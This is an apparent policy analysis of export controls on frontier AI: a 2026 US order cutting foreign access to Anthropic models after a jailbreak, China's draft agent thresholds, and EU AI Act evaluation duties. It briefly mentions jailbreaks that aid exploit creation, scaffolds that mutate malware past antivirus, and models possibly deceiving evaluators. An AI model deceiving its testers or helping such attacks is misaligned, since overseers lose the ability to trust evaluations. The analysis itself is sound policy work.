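Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a third letter, dated 30 June, ended the requirement for both models. Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests.

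### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on one statute and one regulation. The statute is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR. It lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The same section sets out a process for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. In a letter dated 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed it and whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

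At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their formal agreement. This usual practice doesn't settle whether the statute required a fuller process before Commerce could treat the models as an emerging technology.

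The regulation, section 744.22 of the EAR, requires a licence when an exporter knows that an item is for military intelligence in certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela. According to Pocket Law's copy of the rule, the users it covers are the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of a country's armed services or national guard. BIS can also require a licence by notice if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach such users. Lutnick wrote that officials feared Anthropic's models would reach them.

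The order went far beyond these users and countries. A Canadian who wrote software for law firms needed the same licence as a Russian military hacker. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some reason to worry about foreign military intelligence. But it finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

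A Russian officer could have evaded a narrower order by opening an account under a false name or paying somebody in Canada to pass on the model's answers. Commerce could defend the broader order by pointing to this weakness, which country-based rules for online services share. But an American could pass on answers just as easily as a Canadian. The weakness is also a better argument for checking customers' identities than for shutting out Anthropic's foreign engineers, whose employer already knows who they are.

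### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Both legal grounds apply only if there is an export to license. When someone in Canada sends Fable 5 a prompt, the model's weights stay on a server and only text comes back. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the dangerous content of some answers, and any access to the running model.

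The weights fit export law best, but customers never receive them. A control on weights would therefore mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, and Rozenshtein points out that some of those employees might have been needed to fix the safeguards. The list entry for weights, 4E091, didn't help Commerce either, since BIS was not enforcing it.

**Access to the model.** BIS's opinions on cloud computing favour Anthropic. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) left cloud computing services outside the EAR because the provider does not ship or transmit any controlled item to the customer. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes two later opinions. In 2011 BIS decided that a cloud provider did not need deemed export licences for foreign technicians who could see customers' controlled data on its network. In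 2014 it concluded that no software had been exported when customers used a program in the cloud, with all its features, without downloading it.

The 2014 opinion describes the use of Fable 5 almost exactly. Its authority is limited, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was answering one company's question about particular facts, and the programs of 2014 could not write an exploit on request. Still, the cloud industry has relied on these opinions for years, and BIS has kept the first two on its public list.

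For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce also has to show that using a model "releases" technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access is not a release. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, source code or internal design.

The Harvard Law Review essay predicts Commerce will argue that access to a model can be as useful as the model itself, because a competitor can send it a massive number of questions and train its own model on the answers. This technique is called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek use it to copy the abilities of Anthropic's models.

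The essay answers by comparing a conversation with a model to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from it, slowly and with difficulty. The essay argues that a conversation likewise should not count as a release just because conversations can be used to distill a model.

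This comparison is persuasive for a foreign student in Boston but less so for a user in Beijing, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. For users abroad, Anthropic's side must rely on the simpler point that no program leaves the server in any form. Distillation also takes far more questions than a normal customer asks, so it would better justify a limit on bulk use than a ban on single prompts.

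A different theory treats each answer as the export. The statute's definition of technology includes information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets an American model to write code for a missile guidance system. The code crosses the border as soon as the model replies, so this theory doesn't depend on whether the model was released.

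For hacking, the most obvious link is to the 2013 entries on intrusion software, which cover technology for developing such software. Exploit code written by Fable might qualify. But those entries exempt information exchanged to report or repair a flaw, and License Exception ACE ordinarily allows most other exports. The theory also does not match Lutnick's letter, which named the two models but did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop.

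The answers theory works badly for agents too. A model breaking into a network mostly produces short commands, such as listing files or opening a connection, which the customer's scaffold carries out. Hardly any of these commands would count as controlled technology on their own, even if together they amounted to a serious attack.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could also claim the exclusion for published software. This claim seems weaker, because customers could use Fable 5 but could not obtain a copy to pass on. It would also be hard to reconcile with the argument that access reveals nothing.

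Under the export rules as written, an ordinary conversation with a hosted model is probably not an export, although particular answers may be. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the underlying difficulty as one of "access to capability rather than possession of technology", whereas export law deals mainly with possession.

### The Remote Access Security Act

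Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS a clearer power to require licences for remote access as well as for exports. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, after an earlier version had stalled in the Senate. Its definition of remote access covers a foreign person who uses, over a network and from another location, an item under US jurisdiction, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

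The sponsors have talked mainly about Chinese companies renting American chips, but the House's definition applies to any item subject to the EAR. If a model counts as such an item, BIS could require a licence for access to it. Read literally, the definition would cover a student in Boston as well as a user in Beijing, provided the server was in a different location from the user. BIS would still have to write regulations specifying which items and users needed a licence.

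The Senate's version may be narrower. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper by the research institute IAPS, argues that the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure services leaves out too much. If the final law covers only rented infrastructure, it might still not apply to a customer who buys answers from a model.

The bill's existence weakens the legal case for the June letter. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator McCormick's office, acknowledges that the 2018 statute does not explicitly address remote access, and Mayer Brown observes that Lutnick seems to have assumed a power that the bill would create. This is strong evidence but not proof, since legislators sometimes write a power into law just to remove doubt that it already exists. At the end of July the bill was still awaiting a Senate vote. The law firm Freshfields, in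 *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), thought it had a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill.

In November, BIS worked around the same problem for chips by regulating their delivery to data centres that serve Chinese companies. It cannot do this for a closed-weight model because the developer never delivers the model to anyone.

Sanctions law offers another route, because the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But the emergency powers act that authorizes those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this route has an even weaker legal basis than the EAR.

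### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work. Sacks said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios much the same. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon.

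Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and that companies would have to stop releasing new models if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw a model.

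The comparison with other models is Anthropic's best evidence. If Haiku 4.5 could do the same thing, withdrawing Fable 5 took little away from an attacker. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, with a lot of money at stake, and tested only the technique that Amazon had reported. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so a broader jailbreak could have given the public hacking abilities that other models lacked.

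The government has published no evidence of a broader jailbreak. Anthropic says that testers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists asked for the order to end. On the public evidence, a worldwide shutdown was out of proportion to the problem Amazon had found.

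Some observers suspected a political motive for the order. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Officials were evidently worried about more than one company, although only Anthropic received an order.

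### The lawsuit and the threat of another letter

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, builds drafting and case management tools for lawyers on top of Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June, Legion sued the government in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. Anthropic did not join the case.

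Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted. American courts usually decline to rule on an order that no longer exists, so the court may never decide whether access is an export. Legion could respond that the government might issue another such order.

Kessler's testimony supports that concern. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary system in which developers can show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. A congressman asked Kessler what would happen if the next developer did not volunteer. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Kessler's answer will make it harder for developers to regard the system as voluntary.

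Neither model has needed an export licence since 30 June, but BIS has not given up its claim that it can require one. The letter that ended the requirement still described access in terms of exports and deemed exports. Three old opinions suggest that a developer can serve foreign customers freely, but in one recent case the government stopped a company from doing so within hours. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

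### Acting after a model is on sale

Most export controls apply before an item leaves the seller. A licensing officer can block a machine tool's export but cannot switch the tool off once it is in a foreign factory. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 three days after its release because every customer used the model on servers that Anthropic or its partners ran, instead of downloading the weights.

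The letter was also quick to write because BIS did not have to define a dangerous model, choose a threshold for training compute or add an entry to the control list. This speed is valuable for dangers that nobody noticed before release, such as a new jailbreak or an unexpectedly powerful scaffold.

The order was much less precise. Lutnick's order distinguished between users by nationality, which is very little indication of what they are doing. Attackers and defenders often ask a model for the same help. The order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while the institute was testing the models. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, argues that the order was meant to stop attackers but hurt the people who defend against them.

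The new classifier was a more precise remedy than the order because it checked individual requests and left the rest of the model available. It made mistakes too, but a programmer whose request it blocked received an answer from an older model instead of losing access. The developer can also use an agent's earlier steps, which an export authority never sees, to distinguish a repair from an attack.

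Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls for remedies in proportion to the problem. The government could, for example, set a deadline for fixing a jailbreak, or restrict only the hacking functions to verified customers. It would then need a way to decide how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on four questions:

- How far does it take a user beyond what existing tools can do?
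- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn the result into an attack?
- How easily can other people find the technique?

The technique in Amazon's report would score low on the first question, based on Anthropic's own tests. A scale like this would be more credible if someone other than the developer did the scoring. CAISI could do this, since it already has experience testing models. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also use 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, to publish the technical features that concern it. That would take longer than a letter but would apply to every developer.

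The shutdown may also have made future orders less effective. Lawfare reports that it damaged trust among users around the world. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its new model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir encouraged its customers to use open-weight models. Foreign competition helped loosen the controls on encryption interfaces in 2000, and it could weaken this kind of control faster, because a letter to a model's developer does not affect customers who have already switched to a downloaded model.

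## China's draft export list: agents controlled separately from models

Lutnick's letter treated the use of an American model as an export. Four months later, China proposed rules that would not restrict most foreign use of its models but would list agents as a separate technology. None of the American rules on chips or weights had listed agents separately.

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export in Announcement No. 48 (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, under the headings of large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest are in solar power and biomedicine. The ministries would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and require licences for the other 26.

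CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, a translation of the 2023 version, describes the catalogue as one of three main documents that list China's controlled exports. The other two cover dual-use items. The catalogue controls know-how more than goods. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reprints an interview in which MOFCOM's spokesperson said that products made with the newly proposed technologies would not be controlled. That distinction is easy to apply to a solar panel but harder to apply to an AI agent, because the program a customer receives may contain the know-how.

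### A registration duty already in force

The 40 additions are a draft, and the public could comment on them until 15 November. But since 16 October companies have had to register in MOFCOM's online system before exporting any technology in the draft. This duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, and it applies when:

- an exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- an owner in China licenses the technology for use abroad;
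- the technology's owner or actual controller becomes a foreign party;
- MOFCOM tells an exporter to register, by notice or in another form.

Exporters must identify the recipient and the destination, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the value of the deal. The rules also cover exports that were under way on 16 October.

Registration is not a licence, as the explainer site Token Runner notes in *Beijing's Turn* (2026). The duty to register covers technologies due for a ban as well as those due for licensing, so a company could apparently register one of the 14 due for a ban and still export it before the ban begins, unless another law prevents it. For now, the government mainly learns who is buying what, information that usually stays with the seller under catch-all controls.

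On 23 October the Chinese developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the overseas licensing and open-source release of some of its models. The announcement setting out which cases require registration does not list publication. But an open-source licence lets people abroad use the technology, and MiniMax evidently did not want to risk leaving the release unregistered.

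The rule about foreign owners could matter as much as the rules on licensing. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that, before the draft appeared, Chinese officials had considered closer supervision of foreign takeovers in fields such as agentic AI. A foreign company that buys a Chinese start-up gets its private scaffolds and the engineers who wrote them, even if no file crosses a border on the day of the sale. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer cited in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026), warned that the registration duty covers investments and corporate deals as well as ordinary technology transfers.

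### The tests for models

The technical thresholds are in an annex to the announcement. Each entry's code ends in a letter for the type of control, either X for *xianzhi* (restricted) or J for *jinzhi* (prohibited). According to Token Runner, the annex's main AI entries are as follows.

| Code | Technology | Test | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 266504X | Large models | At least 10²⁶ training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten | Licence |
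| 266505X | Advanced agents | 20-step task decomposition, 60 agents working at once, 200 tools | Licence |
| 266506X | AI chip design and advanced packaging | For chip design, 14 nanometres or below | Licence |
| 266507X | Technology for computing clusters | More than 10,000 accelerator cards | Licence |
| 266501J | Large models offered as a service | Training on what China calls its core data | Ban |

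A model needs to meet only one of the tests in its entry. The operations test uses the same figure as 4E091, the American entry for weights, but the test of size can catch models that a count of operations would miss. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which makes them cheaper to train. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight in use and each token of text. Suppose a model has 2 trillion weights, uses 100 billion at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Its training takes about

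6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is less than a fifth of the operations threshold, but the model needs a licence because of its size. Developers short of chips have good reason to build models this way, so a threshold on operations alone might have missed some of China's best models.

The ranking test depends on other companies' models as well. The annex refers to the top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. If a small model ranks ninth in March and rivals release two better ones in April, it drops to eleventh and its developer can export the unchanged model freely. The test can therefore keep up with progress, unlike a fixed number. But public rankings often disagree, and some include agent tests, on which a better scaffold can raise a model's score. A developer could therefore bring its own model under control by publishing a high score achieved with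 a better scaffold.

### The agent entries

Officials had already begun to regulate agents separately from chatbots within China. The website Geopolitechs describes a May 2026 policy document that treats agents as a different kind of system because they can remember, use tools, work across platforms and coordinate with one another. Entry 266505X quantifies some of these abilities.

An advanced agent can plan a task by dividing it into at least 20 steps. This ability comes mainly from the model. A scaffold can prompt the model to write a plan first, but it cannot make a weak model plan well.

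**Coordination.** At least 60 agents can work at the same time. Starting 60 copies of a loop takes a few lines of code, and six rented chips would be enough to run them if each supplies ten agents, as the earlier assumptions imply. Getting 60 agents to share a difficult job without duplicating or undoing each other's work is much harder. This part of the entry comes closest to describing a sophisticated scaffold, provided that testers check the quality of the joint work as well as the number of agents.

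**Tool use.** To meet this criterion, an agent must be able to call at least 200 tools. This is the easiest number to manipulate, because a programmer decides what counts as one tool. *mini-swe-agent* gives a model a single tool, the command line, through which it can run almost any program on the computer. An office assistant with separate functions for booking rooms, filing expenses and so on might have 250 tools yet do far less. A company could also combine 250 functions into one tool and let the model choose among them with an extra word in its request.

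Token Runner's summary joins the tests for models with "or" but lists the three tests for agents without a conjunction, so it is unclear whether an agent has to meet all of them. If any one test is enough, the entry covers the office assistant and probably most good programming agents. If an agent has to meet all three, the entry does not cover a highly capable agent that works alone.

The ministries would also ban exports of some agents outright. According to the wording Wallstreetcn gives, the ban covers high-performance agents specially or mainly for highly sensitive uses, such as critical information infrastructure, the defence industry and core government work. Like the American "specially designed" test, the ban depends on purpose, but it also depends on performance. It would probably not cover a scheduling program for an arms factory. Presumably it would also not cover a general-purpose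 agent sold mainly to shops and to a few ministries, though that agent might still need a licence under 266505X.

Unlike most of the controls discussed so far, this ban seems meant to protect information about the government. An agent that helps to run a Chinese ministry could reveal how the ministry works and where its systems are weak, even if it is not especially dangerous in the hands of a foreign company. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presents the new entries as a way to prevent "the outflow of core technologies".

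### AI for cyberattack

*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by Xie and Huang (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, describes two entries that deal with hacking. One would ban the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI. Mutation means rewriting a harmful program so that security software no longer recognises it. The other would require a licence to export technology for finding software flaws with the help of AI.

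The division makes some sense, since defenders need to find flaws but rarely need to produce new malware in quantity. It also differs from the 2013 intrusion software entries, which put the tools for generating and directing such software under one set of licensing rules. But a general-purpose model can both find flaws and write malware. If the ban covered every model able to write malicious code, it would apply to most leading models, and the licence requirement for large models would be largely redundant. The ministries must therefore mean technology made for the purpose, perhaps including a scaffold that tests each new version of a malicious program against antivirus software until one goes undetected. Such a scaffold would be quite short, and a capable model could write it.

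Security researchers who report flaws to foreign companies may have less to fear from the draft than they did from the American proposal of 2015. A flaw report is a result of using flaw-finding technology, and the spokesperson's exclusion for products might also cover results. However, MOFCOM has not named vulnerability disclosure, which the Wassenaar members exempted in 2017, among the cases for easier treatment.

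### What stays outside the controls

MOFCOM's spokesperson told Xie and Huang that the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A company can therefore let foreigners use a restricted model through a programming interface, an app, a website or an online software service. It can also put a lightweight version on a customer's device, but installing the full model on a foreign customer's own computers counts as an export.

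This is almost the reverse of the American position in June, when Lutnick's letter required a licence for a single prompt from Canada. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports the exclusion for programming interfaces. Reuters thought the exclusion could let developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad. It would also leave uncontrolled the kind of customer who misused Claude Code for espionage in 2025. The draft would ban exports of models trained on core data. The spokesperson described the exclusion only for restricted models, so a company could not safely rely on it for a banned one.

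Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers also stays outside the Chinese draft's controls. A developer needs a licence to publish a restricted model that is not yet public, whereas under the EAR, publishing a model ordinarily removes it from control without anyone's permission. MOFCOM promises to grant the licence automatically and almost at once. The same easier treatment can apply when a Chinese company runs a restricted model in its own cloud abroad, takes part in joint research using foreign resources or helps to write international standards.

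An automatic licence places little burden on a developer, but it gives the government a record of each release and a procedure it could later slow down. No American authority has an equivalent chance to examine open weights before they are published.

Agents that run partly on the customer's computer, such as OpenAI's Codex, are harder to classify. If a Chinese company sold a similar product, foreign use of its model would fall under the exclusion, but the scaffold would leave China. The company would have to decide whether a scaffold without a model can be an "advanced agent". It could avoid the problem by publishing the scaffold, since publication would need at most an automatic licence.

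### A restricted model and a published scaffold

Suppose a Chinese company has an unpublished model with 2.5 trillion weights, which therefore needs a licence. An Indonesian bank wants to combine it with *mini-swe-agent*, which anyone can download. The draft would treat the possible arrangements differently:

| What the Chinese company does | What the bank does | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers prompts from servers in China | Runs *mini-swe-agent* on its own computers | None |
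| Runs the model in its own cloud in Indonesia | The same | Automatic |
| Installs the model on the bank's servers | The same | Ordinary |
| Publishes the weights | Downloads them and adds *mini-swe-agent* | Automatic for the release, none for the download |
| Sends a private scaffold for 80 agents with 250 tools, but no model | Connects the scaffold to another company's model | Probably ordinary |
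| Answers prompts from servers in China | Has its own engineers write a scaffold for 80 agents with 250 tools | None |

In the first four arrangements, the bank gets the same agent, which could do the same work or damage. The licence depends on where the model's weights are and who controls them, so it would not change if the bank replaced *mini-swe-agent* with something much more powerful.

The scaffolds in the last two rows have the same features, but the Chinese company wrote one and the bank's engineers wrote the other. If a scaffold alone can fall under 266505X, the company would need Beijing's permission to send its version to Jakarta. Engineers in Jakarta could write an equivalent one without needing permission, and they might well use the Chinese model to write it.

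China's separate entry for agents, 266505X, applies to agent technology that already exists in China and is about to be exported. It therefore does not solve the problem of a buyer who later adds the software that turns a model into an agent. The American rules on open cryptographic interfaces at least took account of what a foreign customer could plug in.

### Can a threshold define a scaffold?

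The draft's other numerical tests describe properties of the item itself. A chip design stays at 14 nanometres whoever buys it, and a model's training does not change after export. An agent's abilities, however, depend on which model it uses.

Let N(s, m) be the number of steps into which scaffold s can divide a task when it runs model m. The planning test is then

N(s, m) ≥ 20

Suppose a private scaffold manages 12 steps with one model and 30 with a newer one. Whether the scaffold is above the threshold then depends on the model it runs. A threshold of 20 completed steps on average would likewise have separated Claude Mythos Preview from Claude Opus 4.6 in the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack, although those steps were stages of an attack, not parts of a plan.

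Officials could test the scaffold with the model its seller supplies, which is simple and works for a finished product. But a seller could evade this test by shipping the scaffold with a weak model, which the buyer could replace by changing a line in a settings file. Officials could instead assume the buyer will use the best model they might obtain, just as the missile regime assumes the most dangerous trade-off between a drone's fuel and its payload. But the best models can plan long tasks in a minimal loop, so this approach would soon classify a hundred lines of Python as an advanced agent.

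A better test would measure what the scaffold adds by comparing the same reference model's results in the scaffold and in a plain loop. It would probably cover very few scaffolds, because METR detected no advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own general-purpose scaffolds. The authorities would need to replace the reference model regularly, and a scaffold that helped the old model might not help the new one.

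Chinese officials could build on existing work when designing a test. The *Lexicon* from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, describes an International Telecommunication Union recommendation on evaluating agents. Chinese state media credited CAICT, a Chinese research institute, with leading the work on it. The recommendation covers planning, execution and cooperation, for single agents and for groups. A common method would make results easier to compare, but each result would still apply only to the particular scaffold and model tested together.

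The Chinese industry article *从场景到组织* (Huxiu, 2026), on how companies deploy agents, argues that performance now depends on how well developers engineer the model and its surrounding system together. It adds that agents fail in different ways as the model changes. For a licensing officer, this means a test result could be out of date after the next model update, even if the scaffold is unchanged.

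The thresholds in 266505X can therefore describe a complete agent on the day of export. They work poorly for a scaffold sold alone, except perhaps for software that coordinates large groups of agents.

### The ministry's reasons and the reactions

MOFCOM says it wants to keep AI safe and under human control. Its main example is AI-driven malicious code, which could help someone attack critical infrastructure or get around national security defences. It also points out that other major economies have export controls and it has revised the catalogue regularly since 2001. According to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the ministry denies that the revision targets any country.

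The safety argument explains the hacking entries well but the general agent entry badly. The numbers of steps, agents and tools measure how advanced an agent is, so an agent that plans a factory's deliveries could pass all three tests. Global Times quotes no safety argument for these tests, but it reports that Chinese analysts say China used to rely on imported technology and now exports it as well. Protecting a commercial lead would explain why the draft restricts private know-how but not the sale of answers.

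Outside reaction has focused on trade. The draft came shortly after Washington and Beijing had agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that they were also making progress on a system for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents. Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist, told reporters that the proposal showed how fragile the trade truce was and that the United States might soon retaliate. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics was calmer, noting that export controls are usually not bans.

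MOFCOM says that it consulted research institutes, industry bodies and the main companies before publishing the draft. Wallstreetcn reports that the ministry also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated. The agent entry may need revising soon, because its figures of 20 steps, 60 agents and 200 tools stay fixed until the ministries change them, whereas the ranking test for models adjusts whenever a better model appears.

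## The EU AI Act: testing a model with tools attached

Under China's draft, officials would examine an agent when it leaves the country. The European Union's AI Act, which is not an export law, requires developers to act much earlier. A company that offers one of the most advanced models in the EU must consider what others could build with it and test it accordingly.

The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a developer can place a model on the EU market by offering it for download or by answering prompts over the internet. A Californian company with customers in Paris is therefore covered even if its model's weights never leave California. The EU does not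 have to decide whether a model's answer is an export, the question Lutnick's letter raised in June.

### When a model counts as a systemic risk

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which broadly means that their advanced capabilities could cause serious, large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. Under Article 51, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, a model can enter this class in two ways.

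The Act automatically classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations meets this test. That threshold is a tenth of the figure in the American weights rule and China's draft. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer may learn this before training starts.

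The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission strongly advises the developer to include in its argument anything relevant to the model's capabilities, such as the tools the model is expected to use. Safeguards do not help at this stage, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that it is absent.

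The threshold may be too low by now. *AI Act Documents*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes a statement from the drafters of the EU's code of practice for these models. They expected the systemic risk duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies and doubted that the 10²⁵ threshold would remain a good way of identifying them. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists criteria that include the number of parameters, the training data and the kinds of input and output. The Act's explanatory introduction, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes, adds the model's level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to". The Commission says in its answers to common questions about agents that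 autonomy and tool use can be decisive.

Designation could therefore cover a model trained with only 2 × 10²⁴ operations if it performs as well as the leading models once it has tools. The wording leaves open whose tools count. If any tool a customer might attach counts, every model has access to a command line, and the criterion does not distinguish one model from another. It makes more sense to count the tools that the developer supplies or has trained the model to use.

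### What developers have to test

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), turns these duties into specific measures. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it has to prove compliance in another way and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

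Appendix 3.2 of the chapter covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show the full extent of what it can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers must use methods that minimise the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it during the test. They can do this by varying the scaffold, tools, prompts and computing budget, or by giving the model extra training. The methods must match both what people trying to misuse the model could do and how ordinary users are expected to use it.

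If a developer expects customers to use its model for programming, and thinks a state-backed group might use it for hacking, it would have to test the model in a programming scaffold with a command line, and also with the attack tools and budget such a group could obtain. Stopping a test after $5 of computing would not be enough, since a state can easily afford $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy. The missile regime has a similar rule, which considers a drone's best configuration, but the Code covers realistic configurations.

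Developers must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including after it goes on sale, and the Code calls for reassessment when the model or its use changes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer and based mainly on the Code, shows how a company might organise this. In the November version, the developer defines points during development and deployment that trigger either a light or a full evaluation.

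Export licensing has no equivalent to this reassessment, because officials usually decide only once. Reassessment is most useful for closed-weight models, whose developers can act on a bad result. The developer of an open-weight model can also repeat its tests, but it cannot change the copies that people have downloaded. It still has to test the model, because the Act's open-source exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk. Under the American rules, by contrast, publishing the weights normally ends the developer's obligations.

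Public evidence about the quality of companies' tests is thin. The Future of Life Institute compared the published practices of eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, with Appendix 3.2. It recorded practices such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and scoring a model on the best of five attempts in tests related to weapons of mass destruction. Such reports show that a developer tried to draw out a model's abilities, but readers can rarely tell whether the developer's scaffold was as good as an attacker's. In an open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check evaluation results itself.

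### Can a developer test every scaffold?

A developer could fairly object that it cannot test a model with every scaffold, since some will appear only after the model is on sale. Users can also combine models from different companies, as *mini-swe-agent*'s developers did.

The Code does not demand exhaustive testing, however, and one strong general-purpose scaffold can reveal a lot. Let A(m, s) be the share of tasks that model m completes in scaffold s, and let s₀ be the scaffold used in the test. Then

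max A(m, s) ≥ A(m, s₀)

where the maximum is over all possible scaffolds. The best scaffold must do at least as well as s₀, because s₀ is one of the candidates. The test result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model breaks into 60 per cent of the test networks in a plain loop, its developer knows enough to act.

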